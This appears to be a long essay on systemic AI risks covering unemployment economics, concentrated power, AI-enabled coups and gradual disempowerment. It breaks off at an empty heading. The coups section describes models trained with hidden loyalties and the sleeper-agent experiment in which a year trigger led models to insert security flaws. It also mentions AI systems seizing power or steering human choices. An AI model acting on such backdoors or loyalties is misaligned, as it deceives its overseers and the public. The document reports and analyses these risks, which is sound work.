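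Global warming rises roughly in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions, and a tonne from a data centre does the same damage as a tonne from a cement works. AI's emissions therefore add to an existing cumulative harm. An electricity grid, by contrast, has a threshold, because it can deliver only so much power at once. Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity, so they can strain one country's grid even though they are a small part of world demand.

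### When widespread harm is still ordinary

A rare effect can still affect many people when a product is widely used. According to an OpenAI report cited by Bengio and colleagues, about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people. This may be a serious public health problem, but the number of people affected does not by itself make it a systemic risk.

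One way to tell systemic harm from ordinary harm is to ask whether any damage would remain if every injured person recovered or received full compensation. If none would, S(n) is zero and the harm is ordinary, however common it is. It also helps to ask whether each case does more damage as the number of cases grows. For example, emotional dependence on chatbots would become systemic if so many people preferred them to human company that someone who had never used one found it harder to make friends.

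A sceptic could reply that almost any popular technology would pass this test. Television kept people at home who might have gone to a club or a church, and calculators weakened mental arithmetic. If these effects count as systemic risks, the term no longer helps a regulator decide what to tackle first. Hacker and colleagues recognise this problem and cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who argue that different disciplines can identify systemic risks in incompatible ways, with no principled method for choosing between them. But the four criteria that Hacker and colleagues propose exclude too little to solve this problem.

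Environmental law, which Smuha takes as a model, suggests a better approach. A court could rarely establish that one driver's exhaust had made a particular neighbour ill, but governments still protect clean air by choosing which pollutants to measure and setting limits on them. Smuha concedes that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but notes that existing indices break it down into parts that researchers can assess.

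One standard would count a cumulative harm as systemic only if someone could name the system at risk, say what would count as damage to it, and explain how the small effects produce that damage. Strain on a power grid meets this standard easily. Loss of medical skill could meet it if hospitals regularly tested how well their doctors worked without AI. Loss of trust in information would meet it less easily, because people may become less trusting for many reasons unrelated to AI. The standard's drawback is that a slow harm could go unrecognised until somebody found a way to measure it.

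## Mass unemployment

Unemployment is easier to measure than a loss of trust, but it is harder to say how AI might affect it, partly because people use "job losses" to mean several different things.

Only a lasting fall in the demand for human labour, or a very large wave of temporary unemployment, could damage the labour market as a system. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, and most of them find other work. A bookkeeper whose employer replaces her with software might be unemployed for four months before she finds another job. She might also find one at once but for less money, because hundreds of other bookkeepers are applying too, and the unemployment rate wouldn't change. If the demand for human labour fell lastingly, employers would want fewer hours of work from people at any given wage, year after year, and wages, employment or both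 would stay lower.

### The task model

Economists often analyse automation with a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out in papers from 2018 and 2019. They treat production as a list of tasks, each of which either people or machines perform. New technology then changes the demand for labour in three ways:

- **Displacement:** machines take over tasks that people used to do, so firms need fewer workers.
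- **Productivity:** goods become cheaper and incomes rise, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do.
- **New tasks:** work appears that nobody did before, such as designing websites.

In an invented economy, 1,000 people each earn $80,000 a year and total income is $100 million. There are 100 tasks, each with an equal share of income, and people do 80 of them. The number of jobs is:

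jobs = (people's share of tasks × total income) ÷ wage

AI now does 20 of the tasks that people used to do. Whether employment recovers depends on how much cheaper production becomes and whether new tasks appear.

| | Tasks done by people | Total income | Total wages | Jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 80% | $100 million | $80 million | 1,000 |
| Displacement alone | 60% | $100 million | $60 million | 750 |
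| Recovery: large savings | 60% | $125 million | $75 million | 938 |
| Recovery: large savings and new tasks | 64% | $125 million | $80 million | 1,000 |
| No recovery: small savings, no new tasks | 60% | $105 million | $63 million | 788 |

In the economy that recovers, AI is so much cheaper than the workers it replaces that total income rises by a quarter. The rest of the lost jobs return because four new tasks for people replace old tasks that machines did. In the economy that doesn't recover, AI is only slightly cheaper than people. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, which is bad for workers because it displaces them without making anyone much richer. Lower pay could also harm workers. If wages fell to $63,000, all 1,000 people could keep their jobs, and the unemployment rate would not change.

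Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced American labour demand by about 0.5% a year and new tasks raised it by about as much. From 1987 to 2017, displacement sped up to 0.7% a year, while the contribution of new tasks fell to about 0.35%. The creation of new tasks can therefore lag behind displacement for decades, even though it kept pace in the earlier period.

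### If machines can also do the new work

The recovery in the example depends on people being better than machines at the new tasks. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh dropped this assumption in scenarios published in 2024. They ranked tasks by complexity and let computers handle more complex ones each year. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, people always have valuable work and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh considered versions in which machines reach the limit in 20 years and in five. Wages can also fall before then if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds the equipment and businesses that would employ them.

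In this model everyone who wants to work can find a job at some wage, so the disaster is very low pay rather than unemployment. In a real economy, minimum wages and benefits would turn some of this low pay into unemployment, because employers may not hire people whose work is worth less than the legal minimum. Korinek and Suh based their scenarios on different assumptions about human abilities and did not claim to know which assumption is right.

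### From job losses to a systemic risk

The argument that AI unemployment could become systemic has four premises:

1. AI can do most paid tasks at a lower cost than people.
2. Firms adopt it faster than new work appears.
3. Displaced workers cannot move quickly to the work that remains.
4. Income, demand and tax revenue fall together.

The argument depends on all four. For example, if AI could do most tasks but firms took 40 years to adopt it, many of the jobs could disappear as people retired, without layoffs.

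### Can AI do most paid work for less?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time. Models have improved since, and a model's answer usually costs much less than an hour of a professional's time.

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions, while much paid work involves finding out what a client wants, or lifting and repairing things. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues made the widely quoted estimate that language models could affect 80% of American workers, which includes anyone who could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected.

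A job can survive when AI does most of it. If a tax return takes an accountant ten hours and AI does eight hours of that work, the accountant can handle five times as many returns. Accountants as a group then lose work unless customers want five times as many returns. Demand for tax returns is unlikely to grow that much, but demand for software could. Nobody has yet shown that AI can do most paid tasks, although the share it can do is growing.

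### Adoption and new work

Adoption of AI has been fast, with almost half of American workers already using it in the surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, but firms that use AI don't necessarily cut staff. In December 2026 the OECD published a survey of more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries. According to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026), 11% of firms that used AI had reduced their workforce in the past year, compared with 12% of firms that didn't use it, and 39% of the AI users had grown. Only 9% of the AI users that made cuts, or about 1% of all firms using AI, said AI had played a major part.

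Slower hiring is easier to miss than layoffs. Economists at the AI company Anthropic interviewed staff at 58 American firms, and Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the firms were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Only two had eliminated a role and laid someone off. Ten had hired people because of AI, mostly to introduce and support it. The firms were all Anthropic customers, not a random sample, and no one can check how many people they would have hired without AI.

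Spending data seem to contradict the claim that firms using AI are already cutting large numbers of staff. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs. In the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level staff grew by 12% over the two years after adoption, but this doesn't settle what happens to employment nationally. Growing firms can afford more AI, and if they take customers from their rivals, any layoffs at the rivals will not appear in the adopters' figures.

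Building AI also creates work. From January to October 2026, American factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms added 95,000. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributes these gains partly to the construction of data centres. However, many construction jobs end when the building is finished, and an unemployed copywriter can't quickly retrain as an electrician.

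### How fast displaced workers move

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that since late 2022 unemployment had risen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among young workers. These workers were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs at a faster rate.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measured each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates usually take. Among new graduates of the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

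Losing a job can reduce a worker's earnings for years. In 1993 Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published a study of experienced workers in Pennsylvania who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Several years after the layoffs, those workers still earned about 25% less than they otherwise would have.

The main objection is that something other than AI may be slowing the movement. High interest rates and a general reluctance to hire also lengthen job searches, especially for people with little experience. Work is also available. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* reports 7.7 million American job openings in October 2026, or 1.09 for every unemployed person. That ratio is encouraging, but it includes many jobs that a given applicant can't do or can't reach.

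### Lost income, demand and tax revenue

When a firm replaces workers with AI, it saves their wages, but those workers then spend less, and other firms lose some of that revenue. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model of this externality in which every firm foresees the damage but none has a reason to stop replacing workers.

In a small example that uses the paper's illustrative values where possible, ten firms share a market. A worker costs $100,000 a year and AI does the same work for $30,000, so replacing a worker saves $70,000 a year. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the ten firms' goods. Each layoff therefore reduces the firms' total sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × $100,000 = $35,000 a year. The firm that makes the layoff bears only a tenth of this, or $3,500.

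Suppose that fitting AI into the business is free for the easiest job and gets steadily more expensive, up to $100,000 for the hardest. Each firm keeps automating until this cost cancels out its gain of $70,000 − $3,500 = $66,500, so it replaces 66.5% of its workers. If the ten firms could make a binding agreement to maximise their joint profits, they would count the full $35,000 and stop at 35%. In general, the excess is:

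excess automation = ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

Here ℓ is the total sales lost per layoff, N is the number of firms and k is the cost of automating the hardest job. The excess grows with competition and disappears when there is only one firm, because a monopolist bears the whole loss. Automation raises each firm's profit by about $1,200 per original worker at 66.5% automation, compared with about $6,100 at 35%, so owners are also worse off at the higher rate. A voluntary agreement would not hold, because each firm earns more by automating further, whatever the others do.

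The model shows that firms can automate too much even from their owners' point of view, but not that they are doing so now. In its basic version, wages never change and owners spend none of their profits on the firms' goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions and find that the excess automation shrinks or starts later but does not vanish. They leave out other things that matter in practice, such as a central bank's ability to cut interest rates and a government's ability to spend more when demand falls.

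Tax revenue can fall even when the economy grows. In the invented economy that doesn't recover, total income rises from $100 million to $105 million, but wages fall from $80 million to $63 million. If the government takes 30% of wages and 15% of other income, its revenue drops from $27 million to $25.2 million just as 212 people need benefits. If it took 30% of all income, revenue would rise to $31.5 million. Automation therefore doesn't have to bankrupt the state if the state can tax the people and companies that gain from it, though some of them may be in another country.

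### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from the payroll records of ADP, a company that processes pay for American employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a main sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many tasks language models could help with and divided them into fifths. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three, a relative decline of about 19% for the more exposed group.

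This 19% is a relative gap, not an unemployment rate. If a student who would have become a programmer trains as a nurse instead, the exposed group loses a worker and the other group gains one. The gap widens, but unemployment stays the same. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%. Across all ages in the sample, employment rose by about 6%, and experienced workers in exposed jobs had no comparable gap. The gap among young people came mainly from reduced hiring.

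Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved that to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well left 8 points, which could be due to chance. However, if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

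Remote work, rather than AI, may explain the fall in junior hiring. Beginners need teaching and supervision, which are harder from a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer experienced people. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. When Lambert and Schindler analysed AI and remote work separately, a large difference in exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Temple University (2026) describes a separate study by the economist Joshua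 Mask, who found lower earnings among new workers in jobs exposed to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

These results do not by themselves refute the payroll study. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, their 18-point difference shrank only to 15. The two studies also measured different outcomes. Lambert and Schindler looked at how firms divided new hires between junior and senior people up to 2025, whereas the payroll study counts young people in work up to June 2026. Remote work may well explain much of the decline in junior hiring, but it is less clear why it would keep widening the employment gap in 2026.

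In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a monthly government survey of American households to track unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. This group's unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees.

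The official unemployment rate generally leaves out people who haven't looked for work in the past four weeks. Fairlie and Wu added graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. This made the rate nearly two points higher, but it still didn't rise significantly in 2026. Their survey covers far fewer young graduates than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest effect. It would also count a graduate as employed if she had given up on accounting and taken a job in a café.

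### American unemployment in late 2026

U.S. national figures show no mass unemployment. According to The Straits Times, the unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and new claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years. But employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and revisions removed another 78,000 from the figures for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

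A small monthly job loss matters less than it used to. Economists estimate that the United States needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady, because retirements and tighter immigration rules have slowed the growth of the workforce. It added an average of 86,000 a month from January to October, compared with fewer than 10,000 in 2025. A smaller workforce also makes the low unemployment rate less reassuring. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the share of adults in work at 59.3%. That share would fall if people gave up looking for work, but it also falls as a population ages.

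Counts of AI layoffs are small by comparison. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, recorded 121,401 cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first ten months of 2026, about a fifth of its total. Only 1,265 of these came in October. Infobae, which reports these figures, notes that they measure the reasons employers gave. A chief executive may prefer to tell investors that AI, rather than falling sales, led to the cuts. The counts also leave out jobs that companies never advertised. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment, which would fit both the payroll data and the lack of much change in the national figures.

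### Forecasts and scenarios

Predictions about unemployment range from a small, temporary rise to a crash in employment, and some of the best-known are conditional forecasts. In October 2026 Acemoglu told the American broadcaster CBS that unemployment could triple over the next decade. NDTV Profit reports that he was describing a worst case in which policymakers and businesses do nothing. Tripling would take the US rate from about 4% to about 12%. The rate was higher in April 2020, at 14.8%, but it was back below 7% by the end of that year, and a 12% rate that lasted for years would do far more damage.

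Citrini Research, which publishes an online newsletter, wrote the market-crash story of February 2026 as a fictional look back from 30 June 2028. In Dong-A Ilbo's summary, well-paid office workers lose their jobs and can no longer pay their mortgages, and the mortgage market collapses as it did in 2008. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak. These figures are invented, but the story unsettled real investors. It is useful for showing how job losses could spread to banks, but it does not estimate how likely that is.

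Other economists expect the labour market to adjust. In August 2025, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs forecast that wide adoption of AI would displace 6% to 7% of American workers and raise unemployment by about half a percentage point while those workers found new jobs. In September 2026, according to Infobae, they reported that in the United States, Canada and France, an extra 10% of exposure to AI in an occupation was associated with only 0.1 percentage points less employment growth a year. The effects were much larger in some places, and employment in American call centres was 39% below its trend.

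The difference between half a point and eight points depends mostly on how quickly AI spreads and where displaced workers can go. Goldman's economists expect new jobs to absorb these workers, as happened with earlier technologies. Acemoglu doubts it because AI is changing many sectors at once. He also rejected the idea that displaced workers could find jobs training AI models. Mercor, which hires people for this work, had a network of more than 100,000 freelancers, but Acemoglu thinks such jobs will be few compared with the number that AI replaces.

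### What earlier automation can't show

The replacement of telephone operators shows how economies have adjusted to automation before. In the 1920s, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women, and over the next few decades AT&T replaced most operators with mechanical switches. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that young women who entered the labour market afterwards were just as likely to have jobs, often as secretaries or in restaurants. But women who were already operators were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who did work were more likely to have lower-paid jobs.

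Mechanical switching was hard on telephone operators, but it wasn't systemic, because the switches could not do other jobs such as typing letters or waiting on tables. General-purpose AI might be able to answer the telephone, type letters and do much of the other office work that displaced workers could otherwise take up. Workers would then find it hard to move to jobs that AI could not do, especially if many industries adopted it within a few years. Acemoglu contrasts the roughly 80 years of the first phase of the Industrial Revolution with the one or two years over which he sees AI changing work. Employment figures do not yet show such rapid change, and many researchers expect AI to spread much more slowly.

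AI could cause mass unemployment even if it worked as intended. AT&T adopted automatic telephone switches because they worked, and they replaced human operators. Accurate accounting software could likewise put accountants out of work, and greater accuracy would speed this up. Workers whom employers no longer need would also lose bargaining power, which would have political consequences beyond their loss of income.

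### What policy can change

Governments could try to influence which tasks AI takes over. Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson propose taxes and other incentives to encourage "pro-worker AI", meaning tools that extend people's skills or create new tasks for them. The idea follows from the task model, since new tasks restored employment in the example. But an employer can use the same language model to advise a junior lawyer or to replace her, and the model's developer has little control over that choice.

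A tax on automation would slow adoption. In the example with ten firms, each layoff costs the other nine $31,500 in sales, and a tax of that amount per layoff would reduce automation from 66.5% to the 35% that is best for all of them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examined six policies and conclude that only this tax fully corrects the problem. It would be hard to collect, however, because most of the change so far seems to have come through reduced hiring, and the people a firm would have hired without AI are harder to count than layoffs. The tax could also slow useful automation or push it abroad.

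Retraining and help with job searches make it easier for workers to move to new jobs. Kaymak's results suggest that such help fits the present problem better than rules against dismissal would, because people in exposed occupations are having trouble finding jobs, not keeping them. But retraining does little good if, by the end of the course, there are no vacancies or AI has already learned the new skill.

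Unemployment benefits protect income and keep people spending in a slump. They are designed for people who will soon find another job, so a lasting fall in the demand for labour would require more permanent support. A universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly 60% of federal revenue in 2025. It would support people who could no longer earn a living from work, though in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model it would not change firms' incentive to automate. The government could not pay for it mainly by taxing wages, because that revenue would shrink just when more people needed the money.

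## Concentrated power and the gradual loss of human influence

People who live on a basic income depend on whoever pays it. A government that needs workers and taxpayers has practical reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the revenue, those reasons would weaken, and ordinary people could lose their wages and much of their influence.

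Most people might lose their influence to a few who use AI to control everyone else. Or everyone might lose influence, if companies and governments came to run mostly on AI and even their leaders could no longer steer them. The first outcome requires someone who wants control and manages to take it, but the second could happen without anyone planning it, even if every minister and chief executive would have preferred to stop it.

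### Coups with fewer helpers

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs many people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted to end martial law about two and a half hours later. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited that quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

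Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). The simplest is to replace people with automated weapons, surveillance and administration, so that a head of state would need far fewer soldiers and officials. Suppose a coup takes 1,000 helpers, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. With 20 helpers, it is 82%. Real people influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a small conspiracy is still much less likely to be exposed.

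An automated army might also be less likely to split over an illegal order. If it ran on copies of one model, nearly all of them would probably obey or nearly all would refuse, so the developer's choices about training would matter a great deal.

A company insider with no army to command could still train a model to have a hidden loyalty, so that it served one person while appearing to serve everybody. Governments might then install the model in ministries and military systems, and if it helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated a crude version of planted behaviour. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Following such a trigger is far simpler than working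 secretly for someone through a coup, but the experiment is a good reason not to rely on ordinary safety training to remove a hidden loyalty.

The remaining mechanism is exclusive access to the most capable systems. A developer's leaders, or the officials who supervise them, might have systems far better at hacking, strategy or weapons design than anyone else's. Courts, journalists and political rivals would have only older models. The danger depends on how large the lead is and how long it lasts.

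Nobody has staged such a coup, and no AI can yet run an army or a ministry by itself, so the argument is about what more capable systems would make possible. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, audit models for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful capabilities among groups that can watch one another. A commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would also have to trust their AI when few people were left to keep it in check, which would make it easier for a system with its own goals to take power instead.

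### Wealth and dependence

Power can also concentrate slowly and legally. Automation can move income from workers to the owners of machines. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own close to 90% of the company shares that households hold, so a shift from wages to profits would give a fairly small group more money to spend on lobbying, election campaigns and media companies. Grey and Segerie classify concentration of power as a systemic risk partly because it can happen without any AI system behaving badly.

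A developer could also gain political power by becoming hard to replace. A government that ran its tax office and air defences on one company's model would hesitate to fine that company.

Competition between developers would help with both problems. It would let governments switch suppliers, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models Britain, suggests that it would also shrink the profits from owning AI. But competition may also push companies to hand decisions to AI sooner than they would like, which is the main worry about a general loss of human influence.

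### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) introduced the term **gradual disempowerment** for the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes, consent and participation.
2. AI reduces that need.
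3. As the need shrinks, so does the pressure on institutions to serve people.
4. When one institution drifts away from human interests, it weakens the checks on the others.

If all four are true and nothing else replaces the lost pressure, people could lose influence even if no machine malfunctions and nobody seizes power.

The history of voting partly supports the premise about need. In 1918 Britain extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30, after a war that had depended on millions of soldiers and factory workers. Campaigners had demanded the vote for decades, and the war made their demands harder to refuse.

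Automation could weaken the financial pressure on governments to invest in their citizens. In a hypothetical country, the government collects $100 billion a year, including $80 billion from taxes on wages. A school programme that costs $5 billion a year and eventually raises wages by 10% brings in an extra $8 billion a year, so the government has a financial reason to fund it. After automation, total revenue is the same, but only $10 billion comes from taxes on wages. The programme now brings in only $1 billion a year and no longer pays for itself, though a government that cared about children or their parents' votes would still fund it.

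The fourth premise matters because people normally use one institution to correct another. If a company pollutes a river, residents can complain to the press and vote for stricter rules. But suppose the company no longer needs local workers, the legislature relies on the company's taxes, and residents get their news and advice from AI run by similar companies. Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse.

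Dependence on AI would make it harder to withdraw. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares deeply embedded AI to a power grid, which a society can't switch off without immense harm. A government might keep the legal right to withdraw AI from food distribution or defence but never dare to exercise that right.

Not every loss of influence would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent when people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. They might still be numerous and well off. Whether such a loss would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's long-term value lies in people running their own affairs, and on whose influence counts.

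### Oil, diamonds and responsive governments

A rentier state is a country whose government lives largely on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to illustrate what happens when governments need their citizens less. In *The intelligence curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) extend the comparison, arguing that states and companies with AI that replaces workers would lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, as oil-rich governments often do.

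The comparison is useful but sometimes oversimplified. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public-sector jobs, health care and subsidies for their citizens. Saudi Arabia is better evidence that people can live comfortably with little political power, since its citizens can't vote for a national legislature.

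Other resource-rich states stayed responsive to their citizens. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it struck oil in 1969. It pays its oil revenue into a public fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value each year. Botswana grew rich on diamonds after independence in 1966 and kept holding elections. In 2024, its voters removed the party that had governed since independence.

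These cases suggest, but can't prove, that strong institutions help, especially if they exist before the money arrives. In the online discussion of *The intelligence curse*, one reader objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways to show that institutions were the cause. Following the same country over time avoids part of this problem. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo did so for a large set of countries in 2011 and found that resource income did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross reanalysed the data in 2014 and found that oil did hinder moves towards democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of income that had gone to foreign companies. Resource wealth therefore seems to be a danger to political freedom under some conditions, but not a certain one.

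AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because it might replace taxpayers, workers and soldiers at the same time. That has not happened in any resource-rich state. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but Norway still needs nurses, engineers and soldiers, and even the Gulf monarchies need millions of workers, many of them foreigners. However, a government can seize an oil field much more easily than it can seize the income from AI that several companies run in several countries.

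### Would legal control be enough?

One objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Since 2011, for example, Britain's policy has been to raise the state pension each year by inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest.

Proponents reply that people can keep legal control after they have lost real control. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes a hypothetical company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than people do. If human managers only slow the business down, competition gives the owners a strong reason to let the AI run it. Something similar could happen to voters. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a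 future in which elections still take place, but representatives ratify recommendations from systems they can't understand.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, RAND Corporation researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a subtler route that he calls agenda control. The AI chooses which options people see, even though it has no vote. A minister who picks one of three plans still makes the decision, but the AI may have discarded a better fourth plan that no one else saw.

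Owning assets may not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues discuss Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not by itself secure power. Britain's landed aristocracy, for example, owned most of the country's farmland in the 1870s, but cheap foreign grain drove down rents while industry and finance grew, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws. The aristocrats kept much of their property, and many stayed rich.

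A more formal reply, in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), concerns an AI, or the people who control it, with no particular concern for everyone else. In the paper's model, the weaker side is safe while:

dependence on people + cost of conflict > share that people need

Suppose people need 12% of what an AI-run economy can produce. If those in control took that share, the economy would lose 8% of its potential output without people's cooperation and another 6% through conflict. They would therefore do better to leave people the 12% than to lose 14%. If people's work became half as useful, the loss would fall to 10% and this incentive would disappear. Strong institutions can increase the losses from conflict. Laws that still bound the powerful would protect people even after they had lost their leverage, but that protection would depend on whoever enforced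 the laws.

These replies show how legal control could become ineffective, but not that it will. Millions of people let fund managers invest their savings and rarely look at individual decisions, but they keep control because they can take the money out. Delegating a decision to AI is similarly harmless as long as people understand enough to object and can take the decision back.

### AI on everyone's side

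Another objection is that AI could defend human interests. If each person had a capable and loyal AI representative, it could read a 900-page bill, negotiate with a landlord's AI and warn its owner about a bad deal. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that AI would address the problem fairly directly if it reliably acted as part of a larger agent and served that agent's purposes.

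Kulveit and colleagues support research on AI delegates but doubt that aligning each AI with its user would be enough. Companies and governments deploy much of the most powerful AI, so a perfectly obedient system may serve an institution that has drifted away from human interests. A delegate that puts its owner's welfare first might also lose to a rival that pursues only growth.

How quickly companies that look after people would lose market share depends on the size of their handicap. If two groups of companies start with half the market each, and one grows by 10% a year while the other looks after people and grows by 8%, the second group's share falls to about 37% after 30 years. This is slow enough for governments to tax or regulate the first group, if they still want to. With a bigger handicap or faster growth, governments would have much less time.

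### Sharing the wealth

If AI makes a country much richer, the government could tax the gains and give everyone a comfortable income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who can no longer earn a living would then depend on politics alone to protect them, just as their political influence was weakening.

Alaska has redistributed wealth on a small scale since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, faced a large budget deficit and cut the payment to $1,022, about half of what the usual formula would have given. In 2018 voters elected a governor who promised full dividends, though the state did not deliver them consistently. Alaskans' votes did not fully protect the dividend, but they kept it near the centre of state politics.

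Collecting the money could also be hard, because automation moves income away from wages, which governments often tax most heavily. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) estimates that automation would raise the EU's economic output by 12% in its main scenario. If public services expand with demand, automating more of the public sector would still increase the strain on public budgets in all but two member states.

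*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds that ordinary corporate tax would miss almost all of the profit from AI. A British company with sales of £100 million might pay £90 million to a foreign developer as a licence fee, leaving at most £10 million of profit. At Britain's 25% rate, the company would owe at most £2.5 million in tax, whereas a 10% levy on the licence fee would raise £9 million. Governments can fix such problems by changing how they design taxes, and *Position* argues that they should do so early, while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

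### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and changes in how people see AI.

Workers have already won some limits on how employers use AI. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and their new contract prevented studios from requiring them to use AI. But the strike worked because the studios needed scripts, and a studio that could make popular films without writers would have had little reason to settle. Jedlička's criticism is therefore strongest for the early stages, when employers and governments still need people. It is a reason to think an uninterrupted loss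 of human influence is less likely, but it does not show that people will act in time.

Gradual disempowerment is also a rather abstract idea, and one reader of *Gradual disempowerment* on the online forum LessWrong wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. The reader who questioned the Norway comparison also found it implausible that AI would become able to do every job without being dangerous in other ways. If that reader is right, people might lose control suddenly, before the slow process had gone far.

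### Measuring influence

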